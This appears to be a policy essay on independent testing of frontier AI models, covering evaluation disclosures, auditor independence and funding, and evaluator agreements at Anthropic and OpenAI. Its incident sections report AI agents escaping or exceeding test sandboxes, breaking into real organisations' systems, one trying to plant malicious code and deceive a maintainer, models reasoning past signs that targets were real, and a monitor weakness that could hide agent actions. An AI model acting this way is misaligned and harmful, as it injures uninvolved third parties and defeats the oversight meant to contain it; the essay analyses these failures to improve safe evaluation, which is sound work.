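OpenAI also wants evaluators to report their budget, including the number of attempts and the cost. A model that breaks into a system in only 5% of attempts can still be dangerous, because at $50 per attempt, an attacker can expect to pay about $1,000 for a success. Evaluators should also disclose how many results they lost to refusals, and whether any tasks were impossible or had answers the model could have seen before.

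These requirements are sensible, but the guidance leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which was the problem in the Hugging Face attack. Its list includes how long the model worked on a task, but not how many days the testers had with the model or what they requested and didn't get. Goyal and colleagues cite a proposal for "audit cards", standard summaries that would include the type and level of access.

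A useful statement could be very short. Testers might write that they had the 3 June version of a model for eight working days, with its filters off, and could read its reasoning, but that the developer refused to let them train it. Readers would then know that the testers could have missed a dormant ability that training would have revealed. Testers should also say whether the developer later released that same version, because UK AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 showed that they can't assume it. OpenAI disclosed such limits in GPT-4's system card in 2023, writing that the Alignment Research Center had neither trained the model nor seen the final version, and that a reliable judgement would require both.

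## What risks does testing by outsiders create?

Outside testers often run hacking tests on models whose filters are turned off. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, but the machines it acts on often belong to the tester, so neither organisation controls the whole experiment. In 2026, models in several outside tests attacked real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

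Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that hacking tests are especially risky because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times, so even very rare misbehaviour is likely to happen eventually.

### Irregular's open connection

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the US, tests unreleased models for several leading developers. It puts a model in a simulated network and asks it to find hidden information. Some of these networks were open to the internet when they should have been closed.

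On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases, which brought the mistake to light. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models using Irregular's test environment had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases were from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

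In four of the runs, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another run, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

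Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and it blamed the error on a misunderstanding with Irregular. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the tests had run without their isolation controls configured and that the company had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, since the first break-in happened about three months earlier.

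Other developers soon disclosed similar cases. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta disclosed its own case the next day and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed another company's internal systems.

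Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all these disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes three break-ins in three different scenarios. Irregular may have meant only the shared-name case, which involved several of its customers. Either way, one supplier's mistakes affected at least three developers.

### UK AISI's deliberate connection

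UK AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters. It then ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the task, in ten runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

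Some of the test's faulty instructions led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. UK AISI had also named some systems as off limits without explaining what agents could do on the internet. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within about an hour. Later that day, the institute cut off all its users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. OpenAI learned of its model's part in the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

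### Was location the cause?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran itself, so keeping tests inside a developer does not make them safe. The table compares that attack with the two cases from outside testing.

| | OpenAI's own test | Irregular's tests | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Meant to be closed; agents broke out through a shared server | Meant to be closed; left open by mistake | Open on purpose |
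| Monitoring | OpenAI had a suitable monitor but did not run it on these tests | Anthropic generally checked a sample of runs afterwards | General security monitoring, not designed for the test |
| Who noticed first | The victim | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | UK AISI |
| Time from the first attack until the operator or developer knew | Nine days | About three months | Three days at most |
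| Division of responsibility | One company, whose teams did not share what they knew | Anthropic told the model it was offline; Irregular's setup left it online | UK AISI designed the test; the developers let it switch off their filters |

Containment and monitoring failed in all three cases. OpenAI's sandbox was the hardest to escape, since its agents needed a previously unknown flaw to get out, but its test led to the largest attack. Anthropic also checked its recent internal tests and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited, though none of this led to a break-in elsewhere.

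The models' own conduct also contributed to the break-ins and would have been a problem wherever the tests ran. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system but continued. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic described the three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it attributed them to both kinds of failure, and faulted its models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

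Still, outside testing created some problems of its own. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular set up the machines, but the instructions did not match the setup. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began. A developer's own teams can also misunderstand each other, as OpenAI's did, but they can compare records without a contract or a customer's permission.

Irregular says it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Developers set the release schedules, so they share the blame if their testers have no time to check the equipment.

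Misbehaviour this rare is hard to catch afterwards. Someone reading a random 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six bad runs. Irregular adds that ordinary alarms help little because the records of a hacking test are full of legitimate attacks.

A tester that works with several developers can also bring their models into contact. During UK AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public. A developer that tests only its own models is unlikely to have this problem.

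### Who has to contain the model?

In August, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment and its process for approving reduced safeguards were adequate, even though Irregular had run the test. This seems fair because, although the tester controls the machines, the developer decides whether to lend out a model without its usual protections and can refuse if the tester isn't ready. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

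Anthropic had stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It resumed the external ones by 31 August, after asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to four practices:

- Run the test in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic considers exceptions case by case.
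- Before starting, have the model try to escape while people watch closely, and confirm that the task can be solved.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, a model may conclude that any website it can reach is part of the simulation. The instruction still applies even if someone has left the connection open.

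In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing within weeks. The review was to cover isolation, login credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test and how quickly to report an incident. OpenAI listed these as subjects for new requirements but did not say what testers would have to do. Those details matter more now that OpenAI wants outsiders to do further work of this kind. In September it asked for authorised tests of how agents deal with sandboxes and access controls under realistic conditions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

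UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its work. Several of its teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a small nonprofit might not get such help.

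Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. At that rate, a nonprofit with $100,000 of model use would need another $20,000 for monitoring, unless the developer paid.

### Realism and safety

Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing such access is one of the "basic control measures". But Irregular argues that some tests need a controlled connection, because real attackers use the internet. A model that scores badly in a closed network might do better if it could look things up and download tools.

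One compromise is to keep the network closed and offer approved tools on an internal server. OpenAI did this before the attack on Hugging Face, and its agents used the server to get out of the network. UK AISI is instead building controls that allow some kinds of traffic and block others, and its staff must now justify each decision to grant access. UK AISI's approach is more sensible than opening or closing the connection for every test, but it works only if someone checks the controls before the test begins.

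Testers also need to keep better records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that contracts usually specify the targets and rules of a test but neglect the evaluator's equipment. If an evaluator discovers a configuration error three months after a test, it should be able to tell each customer whether the error affected their runs. Irregular has said it will document each test's setup more clearly with its customers and plans to publish recommended practices. Governments are also writing guidance, such as Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*.

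### What could leak from a small organisation?

Even if an evaluator never holds a copy of the model, a thief who stole its access key might be able to use an unfiltered version of the model until someone noticed. Anthropic therefore tells testers to keep the keys outside the environment where the model works. If a developer gave the evaluator the model's weights, their theft would be much worse, because the developer could not disable the thief's copy.

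Test results are also sensitive. Attackers can use a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards until the developer fixes them, and transcripts of successful attacks can expose the victims. Anthropic initially planned to release only one lightly edited transcript from its three incidents, to protect the affected organisations.

None of the 2026 incidents was a leak of this kind. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. But Reuters reported in October that AI companies also worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to their rivals.

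### What would safer testing cost in independence?

A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by having testers work on its premises. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try this from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it.

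These rules protect OpenAI's secrets, but they also let the company control the equipment and the evidence. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They had not verified the company's fixes when they published. An employee might also speak less freely to a researcher who is accompanied by a colleague. Working on site also does little to contain a model, since an agent that escapes a sandbox at the developer may be closer to the company's most valuable systems.

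Remote access lets testers stay in their own offices while the developer runs the model on secure machines. The developer could watch for leaks and stop a dangerous run, but it might also see the evaluator's private questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google and AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by MLCommons, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. But a developer that can't see a hacking test can't stop it when it goes wrong, so the evaluator would have to monitor the test itself, as Anthropic now expects of its partners.

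Security standards interfere less with an evaluator's judgement because they cover its equipment, not its questions or conclusions. But a developer that writes the standard and decides who meets it could use that power to exclude a critical evaluator. Strict requirements would also favour large firms, which can afford security staff but may do other business with the developer. An independent body could set the requirements and inspect evaluators instead. Small nonprofits would still need money to comply, and getting it from developers would create another conflict of interest.

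## When can a reader trust a tester's report?

An evaluator that relies on a developer's money can mislead its readers without lying. Even if its staff report everything they find, the developer can still influence what they look for, how long they look and how much of their work the public sees. To judge a report, a reader needs to know about these arrangements as well as the results.

### How honest testers become dependent

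A developer usually chooses its own testers, which can bias the results even if every tester is sincere. If developers tend to rehire lenient testing companies, those companies will grow and strict ones will shrink, even if none of them changes its methods.

A tester that gets most of its income from one developer also has reason to avoid upsetting it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add that some testers may own shares in the company they are testing, because many will have worked at AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. Others may later take jobs at companies they have tested.

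The developer often decides how much time testers have and what they test, too. If they test only for risks from biological weapons, many readers will mistake their honest report for a verdict on the whole model. The developer may then review the draft. It will probably notice mistakes that make its model look bad more readily than mistakes that make it look good, so the review can bias the report in the developer's favour even if it only corrects errors.

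A developer also has power over the employees a tester wants to interview. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees will tell an evaluator less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

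There is evidence of this kind of bias in finance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study of one credit-rating agency in which two teams judged the same kind of investment. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's business side. Another study compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

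Koivula and Tlaie write that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. The United States responded in 2002 by creating a body to oversee auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues said that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

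A tester that refuses payment may still depend on a developer for access and computing power. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that independent testers must be able to run and repeat their tests, continue over time, and publish freely. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources to run them were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, since they count control of resources as a condition of independence.

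### An invented example

Dependence matters most when it affects what a tester reports. The following figures are invented, but they show how much this can matter.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault. An insider tests all of them and finds 90% of the faults, but reports only half of those it finds. An outsider with less access finds 70% and reports them all. Neither reports a fault that isn't there.

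The insider finds 180 faulty systems and reports 90. It gives the other 910 systems clean reports, but 110 of these are faulty, including 20 it missed and 90 it kept quiet about. A system with a clean report therefore has about a 12% chance (110/910) of being faulty.

| Tester | Faults found | Faults reported | Clean reports | Faulty systems with clean reports | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
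|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, reports half | 180 | 90 | 910 | 110 | 12.1% |
| Outsider, reports all | 140 | 140 | 860 | 60 | 7.0% |
| Insider, reports all | 180 | 180 | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |

Before any testing, the chance of a fault was 20%. A clean report from the outsider lowers that chance more than one from the insider, although the outsider is worse at finding faults. If the insider reported every fault it found, its clean report would lower the chance the most.

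How far a reader can trust a clean report depends on the share of faults that the tester both finds and reports. The insider finds 90% of faults and reports half of those, so its share is 45%, while the outsider's is 70%. In this example, the insider would help the reader more by reporting more of what it finds than by finding more. If it found every fault but still reported only half, the chance of a fault after a clean report would fall only from 12% to 11%. It could match the outsider without finding any more faults if it reported about 78% of those it found.

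But a clean report from an outsider who had only a few days and could catch only 40% of faults would leave a 13% chance of a fault, slightly worse than the secretive insider's. So evaluators can give up too much access to stay independent.

The example also assumes that the developer leaves the unreported faults in place. If it quietly fixed all 90, only 20 of the 910 systems with clean reports would be faulty, or about 2%. In-house testing often works this way, and it makes the systems safer. But a reader who sees only the clean report can't tell whether the developer fixed the faults or ignored them.

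### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

Researchers have tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the state regulator.

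The rules barred an auditor from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they let the regulator withdraw the licence of anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

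The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 in the first year.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
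- In the second year, auditors whose results were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent technicians to a sample of those factories too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their boiler smoke, but the technicians found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the technicians found 19% in that range. A reading there makes a factory look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

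The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some auditing companies worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement was not just due to more honest companies joining the new system. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of the factories as just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

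Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied between samples). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of measurements within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

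Duflo and colleagues roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the changes reinforced each other. If nobody had checked their work, auditors could have taken the higher pay and still reported inaccurately. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business.

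### What carries over to AI?

The most useful finding for AI is that the same audit companies reported differently once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. The Gujarat evidence also casts doubt on weaker remedies, because the state already limited how long an auditor could work for one factory and threatened dishonest auditors with losing their licences, yet the audits were still full of false results.

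The effect is probably not the same size in AI testing. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented their measurements, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything similar. The best-known evaluators also publish under their own names and would lose much of their influence if caught hiding a serious fault. Even in Gujarat, some evidence suggested that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But Duflo and colleagues warn that reputation has not been enough to keep financial reporting reliable in the United States, where a few large firms do much of the auditing.

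Accuracy is also harder to reward in AI testing. Two technicians can measure the same chemical with the same equipment, but two good AI evaluators may get different results because one gives the model better tools or more attempts. If their pay depended on matching each other's results, they would have a reason to run the same standard tests and avoid looking for unusual faults. It would be better for a second evaluator to repeat some of the first one's tests and add a few new ones. Repeating tests is in one respect easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can save the exact version of the model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

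Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory after a bad audit. Factories that had little to fear from the regulator didn't reduce their pollution much, even when their auditors told the truth. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* is right that honest reports may change little if nobody acts on them. But it goes too far in arguing that evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that don't exist, and that they draw effort away from getting such regulations passed. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a day, although CAISI couldn't punish it, and California's governor signed two bills on independent verification of AI in September 2026.

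### Who pays the people who test AI?

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. Apollo Research generally asks for a market rate, arguing that a healthy industry needs to pay its testers fairly. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work where the company's pay depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from developers the company tests. Staff with a financial interest in a developer don't take part in evaluating it.

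These rules and OpenAI's promise never to make payment depend on the results stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but the developer can still decide whether to hire the tester again. A reader should treat such a promise as a minimum standard, since a tester whose pay depended on its results would have almost no credibility.

METR refuses payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its money comes from foundations and individual donors, and some comes from UK AISI and a contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts large amounts of free use of the developers' models. Free use is less likely than a salary to influence METR's staff, but if the developers withdrew it, METR would have to spend much more of its donations on testing.

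Donors can have opinions about the results too. METR's donors presumably worry about AI more than most people do, so they may be more interested in alarming findings than in reassuring ones. An evaluator whose income doesn't come from the companies it tests is still useful, because any bias is less likely to favour those companies. If METR and an evaluator paid by the developer reached the same conclusion, a reader would have more reason to believe it.

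METR also has personal ties to developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to be an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and many of its staff have spent years in the small AI safety research community, which includes many people who now work for developers. Some critics see these ties as a conflict of interest that refusing money doesn't remove, since people may be reluctant to embarrass friends or former colleagues. METR doesn't seem to have answered this criticism directly, but its general conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies.

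Disclosure is a reasonable response for an organisation that needs people with experience of frontier models, most of whom have worked at or with the developers. Former insiders may also know better where to look for faults. The critics' concern is still a good reason to want more than one evaluator, preferably with staff from different backgrounds. People who have worked together for years may share blind spots that a conflict-of-interest policy won't reveal.

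### Funding that came to light late

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. The research organisation Epoch AI created it with funding from OpenAI. In January 2025 critics complained that Epoch had waited too long to disclose the funding, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had already announced its o3 model's results on FrontierMath by then.

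Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he personally believed the score and didn't think OpenAI had trained on the problems. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it finished its own evaluation. Readers who didn't know about the funding had less reason to wonder whether OpenAI had seen the problems, so they couldn't judge for themselves how much to trust the score.

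OpenAI was right to want a harder test, and somebody had to pay the mathematicians who wrote it. Epoch's delay in disclosing the funding did more damage than the funding itself. Epoch could have avoided most of the criticism by naming OpenAI as the funder when it first published the test and explaining what OpenAI could see. If a contract had forbidden this, Epoch could have refused to sign it.

### Who approves the report?

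OpenAI says it reviews testers' drafts to protect confidential information and check the facts, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such reviews. But the contract excerpt that requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing doesn't limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI may never have used this power to hide a bad result, but a tester who signed the contract would depend on OpenAI's goodwill to publish one.

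The excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential, so a tester could have trouble telling readers what it had agreed to, although OpenAI has since published parts of the contracts. But another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has released to the public. This does little to help someone who finds a fault in an early version that the company never releases.

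Evaluators have been gaining more control over their reports. After publishing its report on AI agents inside four companies in May 2026, METR thanked the companies for allowing more editorial independence than in previous outside evaluations. The companies could still decide which of their non-public evidence METR could reveal. A company needs some of this control to protect its secrets, but readers should know when the company has used it. If METR had to leave out the evidence for a claim, for example, it could mark the gap and say whether the missing evidence made the company look better or worse.

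### Could a common fund break the link?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would decide who was qualified to test and would choose and pay the testers. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so that contribution could fund dozens of them.

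Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term, although it is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluations because it considers the work urgent. Its position is understandable, but the change to pooled or government funding could never happen unless someone sets a date for it.

A fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient tester with another contract, but developers might still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, could help start it. If membership were voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a damaging report. Developers could reduce this risk by committing contributions several years in advance. The fund's managers could also become too powerful, because a tester who annoyed them might have no other source of work.

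Paying for a test also doesn't guarantee access to the model. The fund might choose an excellent evaluator, but the developer might then give it only four days with the wrong version. Developers that joined would have to promise a minimum amount of time and access as well as money.

Insurance is another possibility. Koivula and Tlaie describe how German entrepreneurs responded to a fatal boiler explosion in 1865 by founding an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer has good reason to inspect thoroughly, because it has to pay if the boiler explodes. This approach is harder for AI, since one failure could affect many customers at once and cost more than an insurer could pay. Courts would also need clear rules about who is liable.

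### Who should choose the tester?

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit companies were working in the experiment's area, and most did roughly the same job. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised. A random draw could assign SecureBio to test whether a model can break into a computer network, which is outside its specialty.

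A third body could instead choose the evaluator from those with the right skills. The developer could object to an evaluator that had poor security or worked closely with a competitor, but would have to give its reasons in writing. Evaluators would need to stay for more than a year, because learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's accounts.

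Random selection is more practical for checking an evaluator's work. If a developer hired one evaluator for a full test, the third body could randomly pick a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of it. This would take much less time than two full tests, and the first evaluator wouldn't know in advance which part the second would repeat.

### Should testers be allowed to join the companies they test?

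A waiting period of a year or so would make it harder for a developer to reward a tester with a job. The tester would have less reason to please a particular manager, who might have left before the wait ended. But the rule would also make testing a less attractive career, and evaluators already compete with much richer companies for the same people.

A narrower rule would probably do more good. Evaluators could require staff to report any job discussions with a developer and immediately stop working on its models. They could apply the same rule to shares in developers, as Apollo does, or require staff to sell them where possible. These rules are hardest for small organisations to follow. If an evaluator has two experts in hacking and one of them used to work at OpenAI, excluding that person from OpenAI's tests would leave the other to do all the work.

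### A right to publish

A right to publish would directly affect the share of faults that testers report, which made the biggest difference in the invented example. The contract should let the developer remove only specific kinds of information, such as trade secrets, private data and instructions that would help an attacker. It should also set a deadline for the developer's review, so the developer can't delay a report until after the launch. The tester should be free to say how much the developer removed. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected way for testers to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

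But a right to publish doesn't help if nobody knows a test took place. Developers and evaluators could record each test in a public register before it began, listing the evaluator and the general subject. If ten tests started and only six reports appeared, readers would know to ask about the other four. Some of those tests might have gone unfinished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, which the evaluators could explain in a sentence or two.

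### Are there enough testers and enough money?

Money is becoming less of a problem, at least for the best-known evaluators. In August 2026 METR announced around $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform in different industries, announced a $40 million funding round the same month. It has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

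Skilled people are harder to find. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands. Kevin Werbach, who directs a research centre on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the group of organisations doing this work is "not robust enough right now".

METR is a small organisation that has recently taken on a lot of work. Between March and early November 2026, it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a test of the company's internal monitoring and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and worked on tests of OpenAI's monitoring. Its review of one part of Anthropic's August risk report did not appear until 5 November, so readers had to wait more than two months for an outside opinion on that part.

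Working repeatedly with the same companies helps METR's staff understand them, but it also makes METR harder to replace. A rule requiring developers to change evaluators every few years would achieve little if no suitable replacement existed.

Evaluators also have to spend some of their new money on security. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later looked for weaknesses in its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A new evaluator would need good security before a developer could safely give it access to an unreleased model, which makes it harder to add evaluators quickly.

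A common fund and a body to assign testers would therefore take time to set up, and neither would work well until there were more evaluators to choose from. Giving testers a right to publish would take hardly any extra staff, so OpenAI could now offer its other testers the same right it has given Apollo.

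## Can outsiders stay independent while working inside a developer?

Evaluators embedded in a developer try to see nearly as much as its in-house team while staying free to publish what that team couldn't. But a developer that shows outsiders its secrets will want a say in which outsiders it lets in, whom they talk to and what they write.

The idea became a commitment on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down, with embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators at his company "employee-like access". Both companies made agreements with outside organisations over the next two months. Anthropic's agreement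 with METR comes close to what Amodei described, but OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise.

### Six agreements

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate and red-team its models. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. That averages $200 million a year from each company, nearly three times the total commitments METR announced in August.

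Anthropic's agreement with METR followed on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November, each for a narrower job:

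- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
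- Transluce, a research laboratory, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

Some of this work could fill a gap left by the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Only OpenAI examined how training had produced the agents' behaviour in that attack, and one of Apollo's two planned reports is about what OpenAI's training rewards.

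The table compares the terms as they stood in late November 2026.

| Evaluator | People and time | What they can see | Contact with staff | Who pays | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Unclear; funding planned over five years | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal | Unclear | Anthropic | Not settled; Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports |
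| METR at Anthropic | Six people; end date unclear | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Staff can treat them as colleagues | METR | Its findings, minus narrow categories fixed in advance; it can criticise the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | People OpenAI has approved; others only after involving OpenAI | Unclear; Apollo usually charges a fee | Two reports, minus confidential information; it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
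| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | METR | Its findings, minus confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests of behaviour, results and safety documents | Selected researchers | Unclear | Its findings, but not those about models that only OpenAI uses |
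| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Internal models and training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Lessons from the work |

Evaluators who stay longer can ask again when data is missing. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack originally had two days at OpenAI. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Between them, they had at most 18 working days on site, while Apollo's team of six would have about 500 if everyone worked full time.

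### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to accept the publication rights that evaluators wanted. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible, and a week later it announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings.

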